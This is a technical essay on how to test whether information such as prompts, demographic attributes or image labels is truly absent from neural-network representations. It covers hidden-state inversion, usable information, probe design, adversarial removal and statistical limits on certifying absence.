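A prompt can be recoverable in principle even if no one knows how to recover it. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers prompts from the hidden states at every position. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed hidden state, then repeats this for each later token. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tested on GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds each on average. An earlier method for finding prompts recovered none of them, despite taking 6,133 seconds on average.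 Someone who had tried only the earlier method might have concluded that the hidden states no longer contained the prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt efficiently from the last hidden state alone. Trying every 20-token prompt would mean testing about 10⁹⁴ candidates. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, but that computing it is difficult.

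The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, and with finite precision it cannot hold for every prompt. By the counting argument above, there are more prompts of 1,932 tokens than possible vectors of 2,048 16-bit numbers, so some prompts must share a vector. Most of those prompts would be gibberish, but collisions can also affect simple inputs. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that, under certain assumptions about how the network encodes position, adding one more copy of the last token to a long prompt changes the last hidden state by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows. Eventually the difference is too small for the number format to represent.

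Collisions, where different prompts produce the same hidden state, seem to be rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts drawn from ordinary text and code, and found none. Rounding the models' weights to 4 bits didn't produce any either. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the hidden states instead, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits. So a language model's hidden state probably identifies almost any ordinary prompt, even on real hardware.

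### Usable information

If absence means zero mutual information, a hidden state lacks almost nothing that is in the text. Hewitt and colleagues object that mutual information is therefore useless for comparing representations. A list that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, even though the list is much harder to work with.

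Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that takes the observer's limits into account. Their definition starts with a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. Each rule takes z and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. For any prediction that a rule in V can make, V must also contain a rule that makes the same prediction whatever z is, so that the observer can ignore z. Most neural networks satisfy this condition, because setting some of their weights to zero makes them ignore the input.

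The score is the log loss again. A rule that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it 0.8 has a loss of 0.32 bits. Define

H_V(Y|Z) = the lowest expected log loss of any rule in V that receives Z

H_V(Y) = the lowest expected log loss of any rule in V without Z

The usable information from Z to Y, or V-information, is then

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

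Suppose z consists of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let Y be whether they match. The two numbers together determine Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Suppose also that V contains only linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the two numbers and convert it into a probability. Neither number alone helps predict Y, and no weighted sum separates the matching pairs from the others. The best classifier in V therefore always gives a match a probability of 50%, and the usable information is zero. If V also includes small neural networks that can multiply the two numbers, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

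If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. If Z and Y are independent, usable information is zero for every V. But it can also be zero for a particular V when Z and Y are dependent, as the matching example shows. When I_V(Z→Y) is zero, no rule in V has a lower expected log loss than the best constant guess. This condition is called guardedness, and theorems can establish it for some families of rules.

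### Encryption and the value of computation

Xu and colleagues' main example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But if V contains only ordinary language-processing programs, the usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the messages sharply increases the usable information, although it can't increase the mutual information, by the data processing inequality.

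The inequality fails for usable information because it requires that the observer can do the processing. An unlimited observer who has the encrypted message gains nothing if someone decrypts it first, since they could have decrypted it themselves. A limited observer may have no decryption program in V, so decrypting the message can give them usable information. Similarly, in the matching example, adding the product of the two numbers to z lets a linear classifier easily detect a match, because the product is +1 when the numbers match and −1 when they don't.

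Useful layers in a neural network make information easier to extract. In Alain and Bengio's experiment, the amount of information that a linear probe could use increased from layer to layer.

Computation can also hide information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret number into a long sequence. Without the secret, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) can tell the sequence from true randomness more than negligibly better than by guessing. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but haven't proved it. An encoder could in principle hide a fact this thoroughly, and training better decoders would then never uncover it. There is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce such an encoder.

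Usable information limits the rules an observer can use, but not how many examples they have for choosing the right one. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) adds that limit. Its measure can be negative. For example, an observer might wrongly suspect that two independent fair coins tend to match, and give the matching side a probability of 2/3 after seeing the first coin. Their average loss on the second coin would be 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit if they ignored the first. A decoder trained on too few examples can likewise do worse than a constant guess, even on a part of the representation that contains plenty of usable information. With enough data, the measure approaches mutual information if the observer's set of possible beliefs includes the truth, and usable information otherwise.

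### Reconstruction error as usable information

Two special cases in Xu and colleagues' paper connect log loss to Cloud and colleagues' restricted decoder, even though the decoder outputs a picture, not probabilities.

Suppose a decoder g receives z and outputs a reconstruction g(z) of the picture x. Treat the output as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed width, so that pictures close to g(z) count as likely and distant ones as unlikely. With a variance of ½ for each pixel, and natural logarithms, the log loss is

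−ln f(x) = ‖x − g(z)‖² + constant

where f is the height of the bell curve and ‖x − g(z)‖² is the squared error. The constant is the same for every decoder, including one that ignores z, so it cancels in the subtraction:

I_V(Z→X) = squared error of the best constant guess − lowest squared error in the family

The amount by which the best decoder in the family reduces the error of the best constant guess is therefore a form of usable information. In the earlier example of three slanted digits, the best constant guess had a mean squared error of about 67. If the best decoder has an error of 20, the usable information is about 47, or 70% of the reduction a perfect decoder would achieve. This percentage is R², the share of the variance explained. Xu and colleagues prove this relationship between usable information and R² for linear decoders.

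For absolute error, a Laplace distribution replaces the bell curve. It has a sharp peak, and its density for each pixel is proportional to e^(−|x − g(z)|). The log loss is then the absolute error plus a constant, so the same subtraction works. The best constant guess is now the median, which minimises absolute error, although Xu and colleagues write it as the mean. If a pixel is 0 in three images and 1 in a fourth, always guessing the median, 0, gives an average error of 0.25, while guessing the mean, 0.25, gives 0.375. A baseline that uses the mean can therefore make a decoder look better than it is.

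Cloud and colleagues scored their certificate by absolute error, averaged over the pixels. By this measure, the usable information about the digits 0 to 4 is at most the error of the best constant picture minus the lowest error that any decoder of the certificate's design could reach. The certificate's error of 0.32 estimates only the lowest reachable error. The error of the best constant picture, which is the median picture, would have been easy to compute.

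A reduction in error of this kind is narrower than the word "information" suggests, because the family V limits the form of the answer as well as the complexity of the decoder. Here each decoder can only output one picture with a fixed amount of uncertainty. In Su and Zhang's example of predicting M from M², this restriction makes the usable information zero under squared error. With a family that could give the answer "either 2 or −2" when M² is 4, the same representation would have positive usable information.

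A successful reconstruction is strong evidence that the information is present. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) treat reconstructing the input as the most detailed task. Given enough computing power, anyone who can reconstruct the input perfectly can compute all its other properties from the reconstruction.

### Two standards of absence

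Requiring independence avoids assumptions about the observer. If a part of a representation is independent of a patient's diagnosis, nobody can learn anything about the diagnosis from that part alone, whatever computers or methods they have. This makes the requirement suitable for data that will be public for decades or may reach people whose abilities nobody can predict. Nikolaou and colleagues reason this way when they argue that a system that stores hidden states is in effect storing the user's text, and should follow the data-protection rules that apply to text.

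In ordinary networks, part of a representation is rarely independent of the information being tested for. Failed decoders can't establish independence, because they put no upper limit on mutual information. Someone who needs independence generally has to build it in, for example by replacing the part with a constant.

The alternative is to call information absent if no reader in a stated class V can use it. Hewitt and colleagues favour this approach for studying networks, and treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. If only a linear classifier will read the representation, only the information it can use matters. A fact that could be recovered only by an impractically long search can then reasonably be counted as removed.

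A claim about where information sits also means little unless the reader is limited in some way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's internal vectors and the algorithm's variables, then check whether changing one has the same effect as changing the other. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They also found near-perfect matches for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An unlimited reader causes a similar problem because it can recover almost any information from almost any part of a representation.

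The second standard is weak because it depends on which readers are chosen, and a more capable reader may appear later. Cryptographers accept this risk, since most encryption is secure only against observers with limited computing power. But they aim for security against every polynomial-time algorithm, and they trust a system only after many experts have tried to break it. A privacy claim has far weaker support if it considers only three-layer networks and only one such network was trained to test it.

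The first premise is therefore acceptable as a definition, provided that the class of decoders is specified whenever information is called "absent". To claim that the digits 0 to 4 are hidden from an attacker, Cloud and colleagues would need to show either that a much larger class of decoders fails on the bottom half or that the bottom half is independent of those digits.

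## Which decoder to train, and on what objective

A decoder can fail to recover information that is present if it is too weak or if its training loss doesn't reward finding that information. Once a claim of absence is tied to a specific class of decoders, readers can consider whether either problem applies.

Researchers have argued for years about how strong a probe should be. They have mostly considered probes that succeed, and asked how much of a good score to credit to the representation. The question of how strong the probe should be has a different answer when the probe fails.

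### The case for simple probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe has found linguistic structure in a representation or has just learned the task itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The representations were vectors from ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence containing it.

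To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, they invented control tasks. They drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a conjunction. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising the label that goes with it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

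| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was barely better than the linear probe at the real task but far better at memorising random labels. Hewitt and Liang concluded that its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. They recommended choosing probes that are selective as well as accurate, meaning that they do much better on the real task than on random labels.

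Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer's vectors make words easier to tell apart.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, wanted a measure that includes the effort of learning. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels. The total number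 of bits is the description length:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1)

t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i batches assigns to the correct labels in the next batch. A probe that needs many examples to predict well compresses the early batches badly, which makes the total code longer.

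On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers got 97.5% of the real labels and 91.9% of the random ones right. The description lengths were much further apart, at 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. The probe could learn the random labels, but they were much harder to learn.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues, who favour the probe with the lowest loss, rejected the distinction between finding information and learning the task. They pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that maps words to labels. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They conceded that simple probes may show how easily the rest of a network could use the information.

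Control tasks have sometimes given results that conflict with other evidence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on random labels, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a probe learns random labels entirely by itself, with no help from the representation.

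Neither side won outright. Two years after the control task paper, Hewitt, Liang and colleagues deliberately avoided naming a correct family of probes. Control tasks are still in use, and a 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, presents selectivity as a way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) illustrates the value of control tasks. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They scored both kinds of probe by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative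 one (0.5 for guessing). In the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two language models tested.

### Why a claim of absence needs strong decoders

A strong probe's accuracy may partly reflect computation done by the probe rather than the encoder. That is a problem for someone studying the encoder, but not for someone asking whether the information is recoverable at all. An attacker who recovers a patient's data violates the patient's privacy even if the attacker's network did most of the computation. In a test for absence, the danger is that a weak decoder will miss information that a stronger one could find.

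If a family of decoders W contains every decoder in a smaller family V, the lowest loss in W cannot be higher than the lowest loss in V. So if every decoder in W fails, every decoder in V fails too, but a decoder in W may succeed even when all of V fails.

A high score on random labels is an advantage here. The 1,000-unit probe scored 92.8%, so it could recognise most words from their vectors and attach arbitrary labels to them. If it failed to find some property of those words, that would be stronger evidence that the vectors lack the property than the same failure by the linear probe. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because the property might be harder to decode than the words' identities.

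Even an extensive search for a good probe can miss information. For each language, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 deep networks on vectors from BERT, with randomly chosen sizes and settings, and kept the best. They did the same with fastText vectors, which are the same for a given word in every sentence. If BERT's vectors identify the word, as they assume, an ideal decoder could use them to look up the fastText vector and so do at least as well with BERT as with fastText. In Turkish, however, the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.36 bits, compared with 0.23 for fastText, so it missed about 0.13 bits of information. BERT also did worse in Basque, Finnish, Indonesian and Tamil. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to limited training data.

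It helps to try different kinds of decoder as well as bigger ones. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), researchers tried to remove patients' recorded race from vectors that a language model had computed from medical text. The five groups were equally common, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. After one removal method, a linear probe reached 20.48% and a small neural network reached 21.20%. The difference is tiny, but the paper reports that the network's accuracy was still above chance.

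Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks on frozen representations of census, credit and similar records, and reported the highest score any of them achieved. The highest score is the right one to report when claiming that information is absent, because one successful decoder refutes the claim. From similar tests on chest X-rays, they concluded that a single family of decoders is not enough.

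Their results also show that what a decoder can recover depends on what else it receives. In one experiment on Dutch census data, they trained a representation to have the same distribution in two demographic groups. The best probe then had an AUROC of 0.52 for predicting the group, close to guessing. But among people with the same true outcome, the AUROC was 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.77 for an ordinary model, so a decoder that also received the outcome could predict the group far better than chance. This happened because the outcome was more common in one group, so forcing the overall distributions to match made the two groups' distributions differ within each outcome.

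An attacker may also see the same representation more than once. *FairNVT* (2026) adds random noise to the part of the representation that holds a sensitive attribute. It tests this method against attackers with 3 and 10 hidden layers, and against attackers who average 5 or 50 noisy copies. Averaging made the attribute easier to recover because it cancels much of the noise. If an attacker could collect several copies, a test on one copy would underestimate how well the attacker could recover the attribute.

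### When the loss hides information

A decoder of unlimited power can still fail if its loss doesn't reward using the information, as in Su and Zhang's example of M and M². Suppose part of a representation contains one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. A pixel is on with probability 0.4 if the bit is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0, so overall it is on a quarter of the time.

Under absolute error, the best guess without the bit is "off", which has an average error of 0.25. With the bit, "off" is still the best guess, because the pixel is more likely to be off than on in both cases. The average error is (0.4 + 0.1)/2, which is again 0.25. No decoder can do better, yet the bit clearly says something about the pixel, and other losses detect it:

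| Loss | Best without the bit | Best with the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared error | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| Log loss, in bits | 0.811 | 0.720 |

The difference in log loss, about 0.09 bits, is the mutual information between the bit and the pixel. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST-sized image behaved like this, someone who knew the bit would expect about 314 pixels to be on for one value of the bit and 78 for the other, but the best reconstruction under absolute error would be blank for both.

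Accuracy can hide information in the same way. Suppose the bit concerns a disease instead of a pixel, and 40% of patients with a 1 have the disease, compared with 10% of patients with a 0. Always answering "healthy" is right 75% of the time, and using the bit can't improve on that. But ranking patients by the bit gives an AUROC of 0.70. Testing on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would also reveal the information, because the best accuracy would then be 70% with the bit and 50% without it.

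Cloud and colleagues trained their certificate on absolute error, and it drew nearly identical pictures for the digits 0 to 4. A perfect decoder trained on that objective would also draw such pictures if the bottom half changed the probability of ink in many pixels without moving any of them past one half. If the bottom half clearly recorded the digit, it would move many pixels past one half, since most 1s have ink in the middle and most 0s do not. The pictures are therefore good evidence that the bottom half doesn't plainly identify the digit, but much weaker evidence that it lacks partial information, such as a hint that makes a 3 twice as likely as a 0.

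A second certificate that outputs a probability for each pixel, trained with log loss, could pick up such hints. It would still miss some information, because it scores each pixel separately. Suppose two pixels are each on half the time, independently, and the bit records whether they match. The bit carries a full bit of information about the pair but none about either pixel alone, so the log loss summed over the pixels would not improve.

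### Reconstructing an image or predicting a label

Training a classifier to predict a particular label avoids much of this. If the bottom half of the encoding makes a 3 more likely, a classifier trained with log loss can lower its loss by raising the probability of a 3, even if the evidence is too weak to change any pixel in the best reconstruction.

Classifiers are also better at finding small details. Reconstruction error counts every pixel equally, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a detail that covers 4 of 784 pixels changes the average absolute error by at most about 0.005. Cloud and colleagues' certificate error varied more than that between runs of the same experiment. A decoder trained to reconstruct the image therefore gains almost nothing by learning to draw a detail like the bar that some people put through a 7, even though the bar may help to identify the writer.

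A classifier tests only for the label it predicts. One of Cloud and colleagues' certificates for photographs might be unable to tell an otter from a castle even if its input vectors encode the colour of the background, and its accuracy would not show this. A reconstruction could show the colour without anyone having thought to look for it.

The choice of decoder and objective should therefore depend on the claim. To show that a hospital's representations hide a diagnosis, researchers should train classifiers to predict that diagnosis. To support the much broader claim that all information about some images is missing, they should train both decoders that reconstruct the images and classifiers that predict whatever labels are available.

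### Encoders trained to defeat a decoder

A decoder's failure is especially weak evidence that information is missing if the encoder was trained to make that decoder fail. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with tweets, the adversary did no better than chance at predicting race, but a new classifier of the same design reached 56.0%.

The encoder was trained by gradient reversal against an adversary, a second network that predicts race from the encoder's output. Training updates the adversary's weights to improve its predictions, but a layer between the two networks multiplies the gradient by a negative number, −λ, before it reaches the encoder. The encoder's weights therefore move in the direction that makes the adversary's predictions worse. A larger λ gives the reversed gradient more influence on the encoder's training.

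Training an encoder against an adversary doesn't necessarily remove the information. In an extreme case, the encoder stores a secret as +1 for yes and −1 for no, then swaps the signs as soon as the adversary learns the rule. This repeats each time the adversary relearns, so its accuracy averages about 50%. But a new decoder trained on the encoder frozen at any point would learn the current rule and get every answer right. Real encoders are unlikely to swap signs this cleanly, but an adversary that lags behind the encoder can make a representation seem to hold much less information about the secret than it does.

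Elazar and Goldberg tried to fix this by strengthening the adversary. When they enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to between 500 and 8,000, the new classifier's accuracy on race was between 56.2% and 58.1%, which was no improvement. Larger adversaries helped in some of the experiments on gender and age. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the accuracy on race to 54.8%, but two gave 57.4%, and with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. In a version of the data where sentiment and race were correlated, larger adversaries made the leak worse, raising the new classifier's accuracy from 60.6% to as much as 69.4%.

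They also checked whether training the encoder against the adversary had removed the information only from the training tweets. They trained new classifiers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3% across the tasks, so the information was still there even in the training data.

The decoder used to test for absence should therefore be trained from fresh weights after the encoder has stopped changing, and its training should not affect the encoder. Researchers should also not use the decoder's score to choose between encoders, because picking the one on which it does worst also favors encoders that contain information the decoder misses. Cloud and colleagues' certificate meets an important part of this standard, since its gradients never reached the encoder.

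### Recent tests with fresh decoders

Several later studies have found the same gap between the adversary used in training and a new decoder. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods that alter motion-sensor data, which were meant to hide people's gender and identity while still revealing what they were doing. It used a rescaled accuracy score on which lower numbers mean better protection. For gender, the methods' own adversaries scored between 0.0% and 18.2%, while newly trained attackers scored between 56.0% and 65.7%. One method's own adversary scored 0.0% on both attributes, but the new attacker scored 64.2% for gender and 49.5% for identity.

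The new decoder can be simple. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes models trained adversarially to hide certain attributes. During training, the adversary's predictions became less and less correlated with the true values, which suggested that the method was working. Afterwards, a logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the attributes.

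Parikh and colleagues used new probes on chest X-ray models trained to detect fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. When the models were trained without any attempt to hide the patient's sex, the probes predicted it with an AUROC of about 0.98. After adversarial training, they still reached about 0.95. Matching the distributions of the representations directly lowered this to between 0.60 and 0.64 at the strongest setting, which is still above the 0.5 expected by chance.

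A new decoder's success has limits too, because it may not carry over to other data. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, repeated Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on gender and age. Classifiers trained on the adversarial encoder's output reached 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age on tweets by other authors from the same collection. On other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, most scores were close to 50%. They concluded that the classifiers had learned correlations specific to one sample. They did not retest race, which Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier had also predicted on unseen tweets.

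This is a good reason not to generalise from a successful attack on one dataset, but it does not show that the other datasets are safe. Barrett and colleagues trained their classifiers on the original collection and only tested them on the others. Someone with labelled blogs could train a new classifier on them, and it might find patterns that the Twitter classifier had no chance to learn. Testing whether a representation hides the gender of bloggers therefore requires a decoder trained on blogs.

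## How often the test misses information or reports it falsely

A restricted decoder's failure supports a claim of absence only if no decoder in the chosen family could have done better. A decoder can fail because its training went wrong, as may have happened with the certificate that failed on all ten digits, or because the sample was too small to reveal a pattern. No experiment can rule out both problems without assumptions about the data. But researchers can measure how strong a signal must be for their test to find it.

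### Why no sample can certify absence by itself

Suppose z is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. We divide the interval into M cells of equal width and toss a fair coin once for each cell to set the label, 0 or 1, of every z in that cell. Anyone with the list of tosses can work out the label from z without error, so z contains all the information about the label.

A researcher doesn't have the list, only N examples of z with their labels. Any two examples have a 1 in M chance of falling in the same cell, and there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so

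probability that any cell contains two examples ≤ N²/2M

With 10,000 examples and 10¹² cells, the probability that any two examples share a cell is about 0.00005. If none do, each label comes from a separate coin toss, so the labels look exactly like tosses made without regard to z. A decoder trained on some of the examples can only guess the labels of the rest, because none of them share a cell with a training example.

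Suppose a procedure examines N examples and correctly declares the information absent 95% of the time when z and the label are independent. On the cells, it will wrongly declare the information absent at least 94.995% of the time, averaged over the coin tosses. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because for any N, a large enough M produces the same failure.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) uses a similar argument to prove a more general result about confidence intervals for the probability of a label given z. If z has a continuous distribution and the label is a fair coin toss whatever z is, a 95% interval that is valid for every possible distribution must have an average length of at least 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, however large the sample.

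Lee and Barber (2021) showed in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that the interval can shrink if z effectively takes far fewer than N² different values, where N is the number of examples, because some values then repeat in the sample. With 10,000 examples, N² is 100 million. A single 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, well within this limit, but 16 such numbers have about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations. Knowing exactly how z is distributed doesn't change the result, so collecting unlabelled vectors doesn't remove the limit.

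Real encoders are unlikely to scatter labels over a trillion cells, and it is often reasonable to assume that nearby vectors have similar label probabilities. This assumption fails for the two numbers with interleaved decimals. Even when it holds, learning can require many examples. Barber notes that a nearest-neighbour method's error typically shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)), where N is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the error in 16 dimensions takes about 262,000 times as many examples, though far fewer may be enough if the vectors lie near a surface of lower dimension.

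### What a limited family of decoders makes possible

Estimation becomes easier if the question is only what a limited family V can use. Xu and colleagues estimate usable information by replacing the expected losses in its definition with average losses on a sample. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

error of the estimate ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

B is a limit on the size of the log probabilities the decoders may assign. R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its losses can match random plus and minus signs, and so how easily it fits noise. For many families, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

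The family of all possible decoders can fit any labels on the cells, so its R does not shrink. Linear classifiers can't fit arbitrary labels on the cells, but they can't make use of the cells either, so the information they can use is close to zero. A moderate sample will show this.

The guarantee is loose in practice. If every decoder's probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, B is about 4.6 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone then allows an error of 0.25 nats, more than a third of the 0.69 nats of entropy in a balanced yes-or-no property. Reducing that term to 0.005 nats would take about 25 million examples.

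The theorem also assumes that training finds the best decoder in the family for the sample. Logistic regression comes close to this, but a neural network can get stuck at a poor solution. The theorem also doesn't cover decoders outside V. On three datasets common in fairness research, Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, and other families could usually extract more of it than that family could.

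Another theorem limits how much information a sample can show to be present. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved it for any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N examples and is right at least 99% of the time for every distribution. With a probability of at least 96%, the bound it computes is no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 10,000 examples, that is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. This is again because repeats are rare, so N examples aren't enough to distinguish a distribution with somewhat more than N² rare outcomes from one with infinitely many.

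Because of this limit, no one can certify without further assumptions that half an encoding contains hundreds of bits about a picture. The limit doesn't matter for a digit's label, which has an entropy of only 3.32 bits. It also applies only to lower bounds, whereas showing that information is absent requires an upper bound. The cell argument shows that no useful upper bound is available without assumptions.

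### A benchmark with nothing to find

Ordinary mistakes in training can matter more than these theoretical limits. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that make internal routing decisions, such as which of several sub-networks processes a picture. A probe often predicts a classifier's mistakes better if it receives the routing as well as the classifier's confidence. Researchers commonly conclude that the routing contains information about mistakes that the outputs lack.

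To test this reasoning, Liang and colleagues built a null benchmark, a dataset in which the information is known to be absent. They kept the real confidence values and routing from six trained classifiers but replaced the labels marking each answer correct or incorrect. They fitted a formula that converts confidence into a probability of being correct, then drew each new label at random with that probability. The routing therefore carried no information about correctness beyond what the confidence gave.

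The experiment used 100 sets of labels for each classifier, covering 5,000 pictures. For each set, one probe was trained on the confidence padded with zeros and another on the confidence and the routing. A detection required the second probe to improve both log loss and squared error, with the 95% confidence interval for each improvement above zero. Linear probes produced no detections in 600 comparisons. Small neural networks with one hidden layer produced 308 detections, all false.

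The cause was a setting in the training software that kept the weights from the epoch (pass through the training data) with the best validation accuracy, while the comparison used log loss. Accuracy is the same whether a probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, so it can peak long before the probabilities are good. When every probe trained for 100 epochs, the confidence-only probe reached its best validation accuracy at epoch 18 on average and its best log loss at epoch 56. For the probe with routing, the averages were 37 and 42. Selecting by accuracy therefore left the confidence-only probe undertrained, which made the routing look useful.

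Choosing checkpoints by log loss from the same training runs reduced the false detections from 50 out of 120 to none. In a separately written version of the probe, the same change reduced them from 83 to none. With random noise in place of the routing, it reduced that version's false detections from 80 to none, so they did not depend on routing. The same selection setting could also make a restricted decoder test miss information, by keeping the decoder's weights from before it had learned to use a weak signal.

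Even perfect training on unlimited data can produce a gain without new information. In an example from Liang and colleagues, O is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.73 if O is −1 or 1, and 0.5 if O is 0. A logistic regression on O can only make the probability rise or fall steadily with O. Since −1 and 1 give the same probability, it does best by ignoring O and always predicting 0.65. If it also receives R = O², it can give the exact probabilities, and its loss falls by 0.0257 nats. R adds no information because it is computed from O, and the loss falls only because the regression on O cannot compute O² itself.

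### The repaired test missed a real signal

Even with its false alarms fixed, the comparison still missed real information. When Liang and colleagues added an artificial signal worth about 0.005 nats to the routing in two settings, the repaired comparison found it in 0 of 20 trials in each. At 0.01 nats, it found the signal in at most 1 of 20. With the weaker signal, the extra inputs still made the probe slightly worse on average.

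A clue that is right 55% of the time about a balanced yes-or-no property carries 0.005 nats of information. The classifier that recovered race from Elazar and Goldberg's supposedly cleaned tweets was right 56.0% of the time, which corresponds to about 0.007 nats. A test as insensitive as the repaired comparison could easily have missed that leak.

A conditional permutation test did better. It shuffles the routing vectors among the pictures 79 times, favouring vectors that are plausible given each picture's outputs, and retrains the probe after each shuffle. It counts a detection if, on each of the two scores, at most one of the 79 shuffles does at least as well as the real assignment. It found the 0.005-nat signal in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. On the null benchmark, it raised a false alarm in 59 of 3,840 evaluations. The test compares only probes that receive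 real routing vectors, so a poorly trained confidence-only probe can't affect the result.

The test's false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if researchers know how routing depends on the outputs. Liang and colleagues had to estimate this, and some individual decisions changed when they altered the estimate or the shuffling procedure. The low false-alarm rate on the benchmark is encouraging, but the labels there came from one simple kind of formula.

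With a linear probe, the same kind of test was much more sensitive. It detected the signal in this share of 200 trials per setting:

| Strength of the signal (nats) | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.0005 | 7% | 12.5% |
| 0.001 | 16% | 25.5% |
| 0.002 | 43% | 64.5% |
| 0.005 | 95.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

With 5,000 examples, a neural network missed about half of the signals that a linear probe nearly always found, even though it can represent everything a linear probe can. The signals were artificial and probably easy for a linear probe, since Liang and colleagues describe such signals as a shift along one coordinate. A claim that information is absent therefore needs tests with both simple and powerful decoders, because each can find signals that the other misses.

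### Positive controls and implanted signals

If a decoder also fails on a positive control, where the information is known to be present, its failure elsewhere is weak evidence that the information is absent. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a language model that had to choose between two paths in a small puzzle. A probe was used to identify, just before the model answered, a step on the path that the model did not choose. The probe was right on both versions of a puzzle 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for random guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice. Later checks found that the probe's design could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is very weak evidence about the language model.

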